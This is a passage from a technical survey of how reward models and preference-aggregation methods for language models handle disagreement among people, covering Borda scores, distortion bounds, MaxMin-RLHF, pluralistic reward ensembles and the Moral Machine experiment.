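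A fitted reward can rank one response highest even when a majority prefers another that also has higher average utility. Suppose sixty people value responses x, y and z at 1, 0.1 and 0, and forty value them at 0, 0.5 and 0.4. Response x has the highest average utility, at 0.60 against 0.26 for y, and 60 percent of people prefer it to each of the others. But everybody prefers y to z and 40 percent prefer y to x, so y's Borda score is (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7, against 0.6 for x, and y gets the highest reward.

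The Borda score also tends to reward compromises that few people want much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example with three equally common types of reader, who value short, medium and long summaries as follows:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third type | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

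If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, medium summaries beat each of the others 50.3 percent of the time and get the highest reward, despite having the lowest average utility.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward ranks responses by average utility if each person's deviation from the average varies in the same way for every response, and independently from one response to the next. That condition is plausible if disagreement is mostly random error, but it fails when a minority cares strongly about one response, as with the grant.

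### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects annotators' answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was. Their method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and models the chance that response a beats response b as

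Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. A second version divides the scale into fixed levels and predicts the probability of each. Both versions also give r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses, with the rest coming from hidden context.

The first test of the method used artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, option a was worth a to everyone. From 0.8 upwards, it was worth 2a half the time and nothing otherwise, which still averages a. Ordinary fitting closely followed the Borda score, which is only 0.55 for option 1 but 0.6 for option 0.5. The new method correctly predicted a wide spread of values for the options above 0.8.

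The second test used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators had judged half of the comparisons by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful, and the reward models weren't told which was which. In the mean-and-deviation version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data but only 0.53 for the two combined, so the method had detected the conflict between the two criteria.

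Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 percent of these prompts. When they instead judged each response by the first percentile of its predicted scores, the share fell to 20 percent with one version of their method and 13 percent with the other. Accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless prompts fell from 68 percent to about 66 percent.

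The improvement came from this cautious scoring rule. Judged by their mean scores alone, the new models preferred the harmful answer 30 and 32 percent of the time, slightly more often than the ordinary model did. Predicting a spread doesn't recover average utility either. In the example of the sixty and the forty, the first version must give x the higher mean, because Φ exceeds one half only when μₓ is larger than μ_y. The cautious rule can also hurt minorities. Students' reactions to the grant vary widely, so penalising a wide spread could make the chatbot even less likely to mention the grant.

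### Near-duplicate responses

A response's Borda score depends on which other responses it is compared with, so it can change when someone adds paraphrases of an existing response. In the example with x, y and z, suppose a developer adds three paraphrases of y, and people choose at random between y and its paraphrases. The score of x stays at 0.6, but y's falls from 0.7 to (0.4 + 3 × 0.5 + 1)/5 = 0.58. Now x gets the highest reward, although nobody's preferences have changed. Adding paraphrases of z would have raised y's score instead.

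Language models produce many responses that say the same thing in slightly different words, so a dataset can easily contain more near-copies of some responses than of others. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) require that adding a near-copy barely changes the rewards of existing responses, and that the copy gets almost the same reward as the original. They prove that standard fitting doesn't guarantee this.

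They weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so paraphrases share a weight. They prove that this makes the rewards stable if people's preferences change smoothly across the space. The developer still has to decide how to measure the distance between two texts. Stable rewards can also rank responses badly. In the example, the weights would keep y ahead of x, although x has the higher average utility.

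### Reversing a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers one response to another, an unrestricted reward always scores the preferred response higher, because its Borda score is higher. Real reward models calculate every score from the same limited set of parameters, so they can give the preferred response the lower score.

Suppose the reward can only be a constant multiplied by the length of the response. Every annotator likes 300 words best, then 400, then 200, then 100. They prefer the longer response in five of the six possible pairs, so the best-fitting constant is positive. The reward model then scores 400 words above 300, even though every annotator prefers 300.

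Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 about rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. For Bradley–Terry fitting, and for each method in a broad family of similar ones, there is some set of responses and some population for which the fitted reward reverses a unanimous preference. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so comparisons that are numerous or involve large differences in features can outweigh a unanimous one. Later work extended the result to more flexible kinds of reward. Developers often train the features too, so we can't infer from the theorem how often these reversals happen in practice.

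### Majority cycles

A more flexible reward model could learn that people like 300 words best, but some patterns of preference don't fit any set of scores. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores equals the log-odds of one beating the other, meaning the logarithm of its wins divided by its losses. Around any three responses, the gaps must cancel:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

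In the earlier cycle, two-thirds majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Each log-odds is log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the sum is 2.08 instead of zero. All three responses have a Borda score of 0.5, and the fitted reward is the same for all three, even though each loses to another by two to one.

Preferences can fail this test without forming a cycle. For the hundred people in the running example, the log-odds are 0.41 for A over B, 0.41 for B over C and −0.41 for C over A, which sum to 0.41 rather than zero. This is why the fitted reward got individual pairs wrong. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single score can represent the preferences exactly only if these sums are zero for practically every set of three responses. A larger neural network doesn't remove the remaining error.

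One alternative is to assign each response a probability instead of a score. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that no other set beats, meaning that if we draw one response from each, people are at least as likely to prefer the one from the maximal lottery. In the cycle, always giving A would lose to always giving C, but giving each response a third of the time ties with every other lottery, so it is the maximal lottery. If one response beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery always chooses it.

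Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. It trains a policy to win comparisons against opponents generated from its earlier versions, typically with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. This method doesn't need to force the preferences into a single ranking, but it adds no information about how much people care. With error-free choices between x and y, the maximal lottery still picks x, which the sixty people prefer, every time.

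### How much average utility can be lost

The distortion of a rule measures its worst-case loss. For each population, we divide the highest achievable average utility by the average utility that the rule achieves. The distortion is the largest value of this ratio across all populations with utilities between 0 and 1. If each person's less preferred response is worth 0, x averages 0.06 and y averages 0.36, so choosing x gives a ratio of 6. The ratio grows without limit as the sixty people's preference for x weakens towards zero.

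That example assumed error-free choices. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume instead that people follow the Bradley–Terry model, with every utility gap multiplied by a number that we can call k. A larger k means less noise. Gölz and colleagues suggest that if people choose the worst possible response over the best possible one 1 percent of the time, k is about 4.6. Their bounds use the quantity

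g = (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

which is about 2.34 at that noise level. The table gives the distortion when the policy can move as far as it likes from the original.

| Rule | When k = 4.6 | As k grows |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule, with one comparison per person | At least 2.34 | At least about k/2 |
| Maximal lotteries | 2.34 | About k/2 |
| Reward fitting | Between 2.34 and 5.5 | At least about k, and at most of order k² |

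No rule can do better than g because, in some populations, comparisons don't reveal which response has the highest average utility. Suppose one person in a hundred values response a at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 99 value a at 0 and every other response at 0.0043. When k is 4.6, these preferences balance, and every response wins half of its comparisons. The average utility of a is 2.34 times that of any other response, but the data do not show this.

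Noise helps because it makes the chance of choosing a response depend on how much better that response is. As k approaches zero, g approaches 1, so with unlimited data even very erratic choices would identify a response with nearly the highest average utility. In the example with x and y, x wins a majority only if k is above about 16. At that value, people who prefer x by only 0.1 choose it more than five times in six. The fitted reward therefore goes wrong in this example only if people choose very consistently even when the difference is small.

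Reward fitting does much worse when the policy has to stay close to the original one, as it does in practice. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with k. In the construction that Gölz and colleagues use, annotators mostly compare responses a and b with a third response, c, which the original policy almost never produces. The reward fits these common comparisons at the expense of the rare ones between a and b. But the policy can't move far enough to produce c often, so it mostly produces a or b, and the reward ranks these two wrongly. If developers choose which pairs to compare in certain uneven ways, the distortion has no upper limit. Nash learning keeps the bound of g in both cases, measured against the best policy that stays equally close to the original.

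The construction relies on annotators comparing responses that are very different from those the original policy usually produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad reward fitting can be when the compared responses match the policy's usual ones. They note that leaderboards such as LM Arena fit scores in the same way, and that LM Arena tests new and highly ranked models more often than others, so uneven pairing is a practical concern. Low distortion also doesn't guarantee that any particular group does well, because it concerns only the average.

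### Learning the average from linked answers

Anonymous comparisons can't identify the average reward, so *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* considers what developers could do with more information about annotators. It first argues that comparisons can support only the average, or another weighted sum, as a target. Comparisons reveal only the differences between a group's rewards for different responses, so adding a constant to all of one group's rewards leaves the data unchanged. The constant can't change which response wins under a weighted sum, but it can under maximin or Nash welfare, as it did when we added 1 to the forty people's utilities.

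The cheaper of the two methods needs pairs of answers from the same person. If m is the average utility gap between two responses, V is the variance of that gap across people and F is the Bradley–Terry curve, then

win rate ≈ F(m) + ½F″(m) × V

Here F″ measures how the curve bends. DPO in effect keeps only the first term. Linked answers make it possible to estimate V and include the second term, but the result is still an approximation. The two mirror-image populations described earlier had identical win rates and identical agreement between two answers, so no correction of this kind could have distinguished them.

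If someone from every type of user judges every pair of responses, an exact method can find the average gap in reward between two responses. It uses only the comparisons on which all the types agree. For one person following the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of choosing the first response over the second are e^(gap), where the gap is the first response's reward for that person minus the second's. Multiplying these odds across the types gives e^(sum of gaps), the odds that everyone chooses the first response rather than everyone choosing the second. Dividing the logarithm of these odds by the number of types gives the average gap.

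Among the readers of summaries, two types prefer medium to short by 1 and one prefers short to medium by 3. Medium wins 50.3 percent of individual comparisons. But when one reader of each type compares the two and all three agree, they choose short 73 percent of the time, which correctly reflects its higher average utility.

The types agree in only about 9 percent of cases, and the method throws away every comparison on which they disagree. With ten types, all indifferent between the two options, only one comparison in 512 would be unanimous. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that this waste is unavoidable with more than three types if developers want to train the policy directly on the comparisons and be sure of reaching the right answer with enough data. Developers can instead train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores. This uses all the data,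 but it takes more training and storage, and developers have to know who belongs to which type.

The paper tested the unanimous method on Llama-3-8B, a small language model, with three simulated types of user who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The share of test pairs on which the learned reward agreed with the true average rose from 89.6 to 93.9 percent. With DPO, it rose from 67.4 to 71.7 percent. To build the training data, the simulated users judged each pair repeatedly until they agreed. This would be expensive with real people, who might never agree if they remembered their earlier answers.

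### Evidence from real preferences

The same paper reports the broadest test on human data, using 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. It estimated how much different groups liked each answer, then calculated the Borda scores that pairwise comparisons would produce. Changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons could alter the ranking for 306 questions, or 20 percent, and the top answer for 136 of them. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23 percent of the sampling probability between answers was enough to change the ranking.

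In one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When every answer appeared equally often in the comparisons, the third of the four answers had the highest Borda score, although it was only the second or third choice within each group (Republicans, Democrats and everyone else). The fourth answer, "not at all likely", had the highest average reward.

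These figures are indirect evidence, but they suggest that the result fairly often depends on which rival answers are compared. The people surveyed did not compare pairs of answers, and the strength of each group's preferences came from a model of how people choose. The surveys also asked about people's own next car, and nobody wants a system to pick one answer to that question for the whole population.

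The other failures have less evidence from people. Procaccia and colleagues tested near-duplicate responses to a single prompt, with language models as annotators, and found that the copies affected the standard reward significantly more than the weighted one. The reversal of unanimous preferences and the extreme cases of distortion come from populations that researchers constructed for proofs. Wills and colleagues leave it to future work to find a way to estimate from real data how far preferences depart from a single score.

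## How does dividing people into subpopulations change the result?

Several failures of a single reward come from treating everyone as one population. A developer could divide people into groups and either look for one option acceptable to every group or give each group its own option. Either way, someone has to decide which group each person belongs to, and that decision can change the result even if everyone's preferences stay the same.

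### Grouping patients by the plan that suits them

Two people's utilities can differ a lot without the difference mattering to the decision. Chajewska and colleagues took this as their starting point in *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, which they first presented in 1998, two years before the mixture model of prenatal patients. They measured the distance between two women by how much each would lose if she followed the other's best plan:

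loss to i from j's plan = EUᵢ(best plan for i) − EUᵢ(best plan for j)

distance between i and j = average of the loss to i and the loss to j

EUᵢ is a plan's expected utility, calculated from woman i's own utilities and the medical risks at a given age.

Suppose the only plans are to have a test or not. Anna's expected utility is 0.94 without the test and 0.90 with it. Beth's is 0.85 without it and 0.93 with it. Anna would lose 0.04 by following Beth's plan and Beth would lose 0.08 by following Anna's, so the distance between them is the average, 0.06. Carol's expected utility is 0.60 without the test and 0.50 with it. These values are much lower than Anna's, but her distance from Anna is zero because neither should have the test. An ordinary geometric distance between their lists of utilities would be large, and it would give a very unlikely outcome as much weight as a common one.

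The algorithm starts with each woman in a group of her own and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. It then represents each group by the member whose best plan would cause the smallest total loss to the others if they followed it.

Chajewska and colleagues tried this on 55 women from the San Francisco study. Their model allowed 18 plans, such as having CVS first and amniocentesis only if the result was positive. Only four plans were best for any of the women. One suited women with relatively little fear of having a child with Down's syndrome, and another suited women who feared it greatly. A third suited women who feared it about as much as aborting a healthy fetus. The fourth was best for a woman who was also very afraid of aborting a healthy fetus and put a very high value on knowing early. Women with the same best plan sometimes had very different utilities.

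The same four plans came up at every age, but the sizes of the groups changed because the risk of Down's syndrome rises with the mother's age. Some women had the same best plan at 18 as at 45, while others changed groups even though the model assumed their utilities stayed the same.

To place a new patient in a group, the program asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether she prefers one outcome to another or to a gamble with fixed odds. It needed at most six questions for a teenager and five for a 45-year-old, whereas a full interview would have required values for 22 outcomes. The most important question for teenagers was how bad it would be to have a child with Down's syndrome after declining all tests. For 45-year-olds, attitudes to abortion and miscarriage mattered more.

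Chajewska and colleagues also checked how much utility women would lose if the program classified them without having seen their data. As the number of groups increased, the loss fell at first, then rose again. It was lowest with more than four groups, even though there were only four useful plans. Women can have the same best plan for different reasons, and a few simple questions identify two uniform groups more easily than one mixed group. With too many groups, the questions start to fit chance patterns in a small sample.

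The later mixture model found three subpopulations among women from the same study because it grouped them by the pattern of their utilities. The right grouping depends on the decision, so neither three nor four is the true number of kinds of patient. For example, a safer test could change which plans are best, and therefore which women should be grouped together, even if no woman's preferences changed.

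### Demographics, earlier answers and written profiles

Most developers don't have a list of plans to group people by, but they could use demographic categories, people's earlier answers, or a description of what each person seems to value. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compares how well each of these predicts what an individual will say next.

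The value profiles are short written lists of values a person might hold, such as "high tolerance for offensive language". A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote each list after reading some of the person's answers. A smaller model then used the list to predict the person's answers to other questions. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly for people it had not seen in training.

| Information about the person | Political opinions | Hate speech | Toxic chatbot conversations |
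|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 70.5 | 71.8 |
| All demographic answers | 61.0 | 70.7 | 71.6 |
| Which of eight profile groups they fit best | 60.8 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| Their own value profile | 60.3 | 74.8 | 75.7 |
| Up to 32 earlier answers (16 for toxicity) | 62.3 | 76.3 | 77.0 |

Demographics helped a lot only with political opinions, and most of that gain came from asking about ideology, which gave 59.2 percent by itself. Knowing someone's age, race, gender and education barely helped with hate speech and toxicity.

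To form the profile groups, Sorensen and colleagues searched 100 people's profiles for the two, four or eight that best predicted everyone's answers, assigning each person to the profile that fitted them best. Unlike many clustering methods, this works even if no two people answered the same question. On political opinions, one group consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the algorithm was not given anyone's ideology. The toxicity groups cut across every demographic category. They differed mainly in how much rudeness people tolerated, and two groups were enough to reach 75.6 percent accuracy. For hate speech, predictions using two groups were slightly worse than those using no information, and improved on them only with at least four groups. The useful number of groups therefore depends on the subject as well as the decision.

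Knowing which of these groups a person belongs to still helps fairly little in predicting their answers. Even a person's own earlier answers improved the predictions by only 5 to 10 percentage points. Some of the remaining error must come from people answering inconsistently, but a group's average is a poor substitute for asking someone what they want.

Written profiles can also be wrong. When two smaller models wrote the toxicity profiles, the predictions were no better than predictions made with no information. Sorensen and colleagues note that a profile is partly a guess, because different values can lead to the same answers, and that people may not want a system to infer their values. But someone can read a profile and correct it. Sorensen and colleagues would still collect demographic data to check whether a system serves some groups badly. I think that's right, because the groups that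 best predict people's answers may not be the groups that a system harms.

### How the partition can decide the outcome

Suppose an AI system has to choose X or Y for a hundred people of three types:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Type a (50 people) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Type b (30 people) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Type c (20 people) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average over all hundred | 0.68 | 0.46 |

X has the higher average however we group people. If we average within each group and then weight the groups by size, we always get 0.68 and 0.46.

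Suppose the designer wants to protect the worst-off group. They can apply maximin to groups instead of people, finding the lowest group average under each option and choosing the option where that average is highest. The choice then depends on how people are divided into groups.

| Groups | Lowest group average under X | Lowest group average under Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 0.68 | 0.46 | X |
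| a and b merged, c separate | 0.60 | 0.30 | X |
| b and c merged, a separate | 0.36 | 0.42 | Y |
| a and c merged, b separate | 0.20 | 0.44 | Y |
| All three separate | 0.20 | 0.30 | Y |

Merging a and b hides the thirty people who get only 0.2 from X, because the fifty satisfied people in their group raise its average to 0.7. If b and c are merged instead, their group's average favours Y, so the rule chooses Y to protect the group, even though the twenty people of type c prefer X and get 0.3 from Y.

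Whoever draws the groups can therefore choose the winner without misreporting any preferences. Very small groups don't fully solve this, because there is less data on each one, and with groups of one the rule lets the worst-off person decide. A designer who wants to protect groups should at least rerun the calculation with several plausible groupings. If the winner changes, the designer needs a reason for the chosen grouping that doesn't depend on which option it favours.

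### Protecting the worst-off group of annotators

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied this rule to language models. The developer first chooses the number of groups, and a version of the EM algorithm assigns each annotator wholly to the group whose reward model best predicts their choices. The method then trains one policy for everyone. At each step, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy.

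They first showed how badly a single reward model can serve a minority. They simulated two groups of users with different preferences and trained one reward model on both. When the groups were the same size, the model agreed with 67 percent of the first group's choices and 70 percent of the second's. When the first group was ten times larger, the model agreed with 72 percent of the first group's choices but only 42 percent of the second's.

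Policies trained on such rewards had the same problem. In one test, GPT-4 judged how often each trained model's answers beat those of the original model, according to each group's preferences:

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward, equal numbers | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF learned its groups from equal numbers of both kinds of user, so the fairest comparison is with the first row. It still did better, especially for the second group. But the test was easy in one respect, because the users fell into two groups and the developer had set the algorithm to look for two.

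A small minority is harder to represent because its reward model has few comparisons to learn from. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated an experiment in which the majority liked positive film reviews and the minority liked short ones. MaxMin-RLHF came close to treating the two groups equally only when the minority supplied at least about 20 percent of the data. Below that share, the method's protection of the minority relied on an inaccurate model of that group's preferences.

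The method assumes that all groups care about the same few underlying traits but weight them differently. It learns the traits from everybody's comparisons and needs a group's own data only to learn that group's weights. This raised win rates by up to 20 percent over MaxMin-RLHF in tests that included mathematical reasoning and dialogue. The method should help less when a minority cares about something that nobody else does, since the majority's data would contain little information about it.

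More comparison data can't show which group is worst off, because comparisons don't determine each group's zero point. In the example above, comparisons could show that type a prefers X by 0.5, type b prefers Y by 0.3 and type c prefers X by 0.3. Suppose the developer sets each type's zero halfway between its two rewards. The lowest score under X is then −0.15, from type b, and the lowest under Y is −0.25, from type a. The rule therefore chooses X, although it chose Y for the same three groups with the original utilities. A developer who uses this method is assuming that a reward of zero is equally good for every group.

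Combining the groups' rewards is a separate step from learning them. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (2025) compares ways to combine them. In its setup, each group keeps its own reward model and scores candidate responses sent by a central server, which combines the scores into a reward for training. A developer can therefore compare maximin with an average, or with weights that change during training, without collecting the preference data again.

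### Guarantees for overlapping groups

Maximin also gives no reason to help anyone except the worst-off group. If no policy can raise that group above 0.3, maximin rates all policies that give it 0.3 and the other groups more as equally good. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) instead compares each group's result with the best result that group could have had. In effect, it calculates the previous section's distortion measure separately for each group.

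The policy can respond differently to different groups of users. The developer specifies these groups in advance, and they may overlap. A chatbot often has information about a user from settings, custom instructions or earlier conversations, and it can use this to choose a response.

Overlapping groups make the problem difficult because a retired coffee expert, for example, can get only one response, even if retired people and coffee experts prefer different ones. Training a separate policy for every combination of memberships would avoid this conflict, but 20 groups could produce more than a million combinations. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep one set of response probabilities per group and choose a response for each user from a weighted mixture of the sets for that user's groups. After each comparison, the method adjusts the sets and gives more weight to the sets that would have done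 better.

They prove that, with enough data, no single policy beats theirs by a noticeable average margin in comparisons within any named group. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, every group's distortion is at most the value Gölz and colleagues found for a whole population, which is 2.34 at the noise level used earlier. At that level, each group gets at least 43 percent of the average utility its own best single policy would provide. The method needs only one comparison per person. The number of people needed grows slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share, so protecting a group of 1 percent takes about ten times as many people as protecting one of 10 percent.

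A limit of 2.34 is weak, but it improves when a group's members want similar things, and approaches 1 if they all share a favourite that the policy is free to choose. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, no method can improve on the general limit. For toxicity, where demographics predicted almost nothing, dividing people into demographic groups would probably improve the guarantee very little.

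Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with overlapping groups defined by traits such as age, expertise and having children. The worst group's distortion averaged 1.08 with the method, compared with 1.12 for serving the coffees at random and 1.28 for Nash learning, which served everyone the same mixture. A distortion of 1.28 means that some group could have had 28 percent more utility from a mixture of its own. Nash learning raised the population's average utility but left several groups worse off than random choice did.

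These differences may not carry over to other settings. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, so the groups were probably more informative than ones a developer would choose without seeing any ratings. The researchers also required every policy to stay fairly close to a random choice.

### Reward ensembles without groups

A developer can represent disagreement without deciding who belongs to which group. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) learn several reward functions whose weights sum to one. The collection is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score the first higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If 63 percent of annotators prefer one response, functions with a combined weight of 0.63 should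 score it higher.

This approach needs several annotators per comparison but no record of who they were. It also lets people agree with different groups on different questions, which assigning each person to one fixed group doesn't allow. Finding a perfectly calibrated collection of reward functions is computationally intractable in general, so the practical method adds one function at a time. It trains each new function on the errors left by the existing ones, then readjusts all the weights.

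On four datasets, two to four reward functions matched the annotators' split more closely than any single function that always picks one response. The improvement levelled off at about six functions. This comparison is weak evidence for the method, since an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward can also predict a split, such as a 63 percent win rate. The stronger argument is that each function can be used to train a separate policy, so the policies can differ as people do.

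The functions don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people. In the running example, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 60 to 40. A different hundred people would produce the same results if 20 ranked them A, B, C, 40 ranked them A, C, B and 40 ranked them B, C, A. A perfectly calibrated collection could match this second population and suggest that 40 percent of people like B best, even though none of the original hundred do. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't rule this out.

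A calibrated collection can also include a function that represents extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove the functions that disagree most with the population without losing much calibration. But an unusual function may represent a real minority, and its disagreement with the majority doesn't show whether the views it represents are dangerous or just unpopular.

### Serving several policies

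Once a developer has several policies, Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use them. The system can show the user a range of answers or merge them into one, it can choose a policy that matches the user's stated preferences, or it can pick a policy at random with probability proportional to its weight.

Random choice preserves variety, which is useful for tasks such as generating images, but it is a poor way to satisfy people when the system could have asked what they prefer. In the running example, giving everyone A with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4 produces an average utility of 0.52, while always choosing A produces 0.6. Giving each person their favourite raises the average to 1. Brodkey and colleagues use a similar example to show that a policy that adapts to its users can beat every policy that doesn't. An and Du compare this change to replacing a single-winner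 election with a multi-winner one, and point to methods that infer people's types and train a policy for each type at the same time.

The gain depends on identifying people correctly. If the system guesses each type with equal accuracy and serves A or C accordingly, the average utility equals the share of correct guesses, so more than 60 percent of guesses must be right to beat giving everybody A. Demographics revealed little about people's views on toxicity, so it would often be better to ask people. For example, a chatbot that advises students on college admissions can ask whether a student would like to hear about grants instead of inferring the family's income from the student's writing.

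Dividing people into groups can also leave some of them worse off. If the system in the X and Y example could separate type a but not tell b and c apart, it would give X to type a and Y to the other two. Compared with treating everyone the same, this would raise the population's average from 0.68 to 0.71, but the twenty people of type c would fall from 0.6 to 0.3. Brodkey and colleagues' method could protect them only if the developer had named type c as a group and the system could recognise its members.

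Halpern and colleagues prefer a small number of policies partly because tailoring answers to each individual could reinforce biases and create echo chambers. On highly contested subjects, they think a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, may be better than an answer that reflects the population's views.

Some decisions can't be personalised because what one person gets also determines what happens to others. If A, B and C are sites for a town's only hospital, sixty people can't have it at A while forty have it at C. Nor can each person have their own rule for how a self-driving car trades its passengers' safety against that of pedestrians, or for who receives a donated kidney. A chatbot's tone can follow each user's taste, but whether it explains how to make a weapon can't, because the people at risk are mostly not the ones asking.

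Many decisions are partly shared. A social media site can hide rude posts from people who dislike them and show them to everyone else. But a post that threatens someone affects that person even if their own filter hides it, because other people can still read it. A developer can therefore personalise the filter but still needs one rule for removing posts. To set that rule, the developer has to choose the groups and how to weigh them, just as in the choice between X and Y.

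## What happened when surveyed values were used to make decisions?

Researchers who tried to base shared decisions on surveyed values started with questions such as how a self-driving car should choose between lives and who should receive a donated kidney. They wrote programs to make these choices and tested them, mostly in simulation. Later projects did the same for food donations and for a language model's answers.

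### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. It shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and asks which of two groups the car should spare. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of the visitors' decisions, from 233 countries and territories.

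Each session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other 12 test six attributes twice each: species, number of lives, age, gender, fitness and social status. The site also randomly varies whether the car has to swerve, whether the potential victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The researchers can therefore estimate the effect of each of the nine attributes averaged over the others. They measure it as the probability of sparing characters with an attribute minus the probability of sparing characters with its opposite. The difference for young against elderly characters was 0.49, so people spared the young about 75 percent of the time. People also strongly preferred sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. They had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless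 people.

Like other averages of single choices, these results don't show whether three quarters of people always spare the young or everybody does so three times out of four. Demographics explained little of the variation. Among the 492,921 users who filled in a demographic survey, differences in age, education, gender, income, politics and religion changed each effect by less than 0.1, and none reversed a preference.

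Awad and colleagues found larger differences between countries. They took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, described each by its nine effects, and repeatedly merged the most similar ones. This produced three clusters:

- A Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- An Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for sparing the young was much weaker.
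- A Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. It had stronger preferences for sparing the young, women and the fit, and a weaker preference for humans over pets.

The researchers standardised the nine effects before grouping countries into clusters, so a disagreement about fitness counted as much as one about the number of lives. The clusters are based on each country's average answers, so a person in Japan may have more in common with the average Canadian than with the average person in Japan.

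Awad and colleagues describe their self-selected sample as close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people interested in driverless cars, and warn policymakers not to treat it as the final word. They also point out that countries culturally closer to the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, gave answers more similar to American ones (a correlation of 0.49). This is good evidence that the site detected real cultural differences. But a sample of young enthusiasts in every country could accurately reflect the differences between countries and still misrepresent what each country's population thinks.

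The dilemmas are also unlike the decisions a car would face. On the website, there is no doubt about who everyone is or who will die. A real car has uncertain information about both, and as Awad and colleagues acknowledge, it will more often have to divide a risk of harm among people than choose a victim. The answers don't show how much extra risk respondents would accept for an adult to make a child safer, which a standard gamble could have measured.

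The law might forbid acting on a preference, even if it was measured perfectly. In 2017, a German government commission proposed that self-driving cars should never distinguish between people by personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the data, to spare the young. Awad and colleagues don't think policymakers have to follow the public on this, but they expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children.

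### A model for every voter

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned the website's data into a program that could choose. They used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people. They described each outcome by 23 features, mainly how many characters of each of 20 types it involved, such as "girl", "male executive" or "dog". Each voter has a list of weights β on these features, and the model gives the probability that the voter picks outcome x over outcome z as

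P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

Here β · (x − z) multiplies each difference in features by the voter's weight on that feature and adds up the results, and Φ is the normal curve used earlier. The program estimates β separately for each voter, then averages all 1.3 million lists of weights into one. In an emergency, the car would choose the outcome that scores highest on the average weights. Noothigattu and colleagues intend this only for dilemmas that the car has no technical way to avoid and the law doesn't settle.

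They call the system voting-based, and they prove that the choice of voting rule makes no difference. Given the average weights, the Borda count, the Copeland rule, plurality voting and most other common rules all accept the highest-scoring outcome as a winner. This agreement is not very reassuring, because the averaging has already replaced 1.3 million people with one noisy voter and so removed the lasting disagreements that make voting rules produce different results.

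Averaging the weights amounts to adding up voters' utilities, measured in units of the noise in their answers. If sixty voters prefer x to y by 2 units and forty prefer y to x by 10, x would get about 59 percent of votes drawn from each voter's own model, but y wins by 2.8 units when the weights are averaged.

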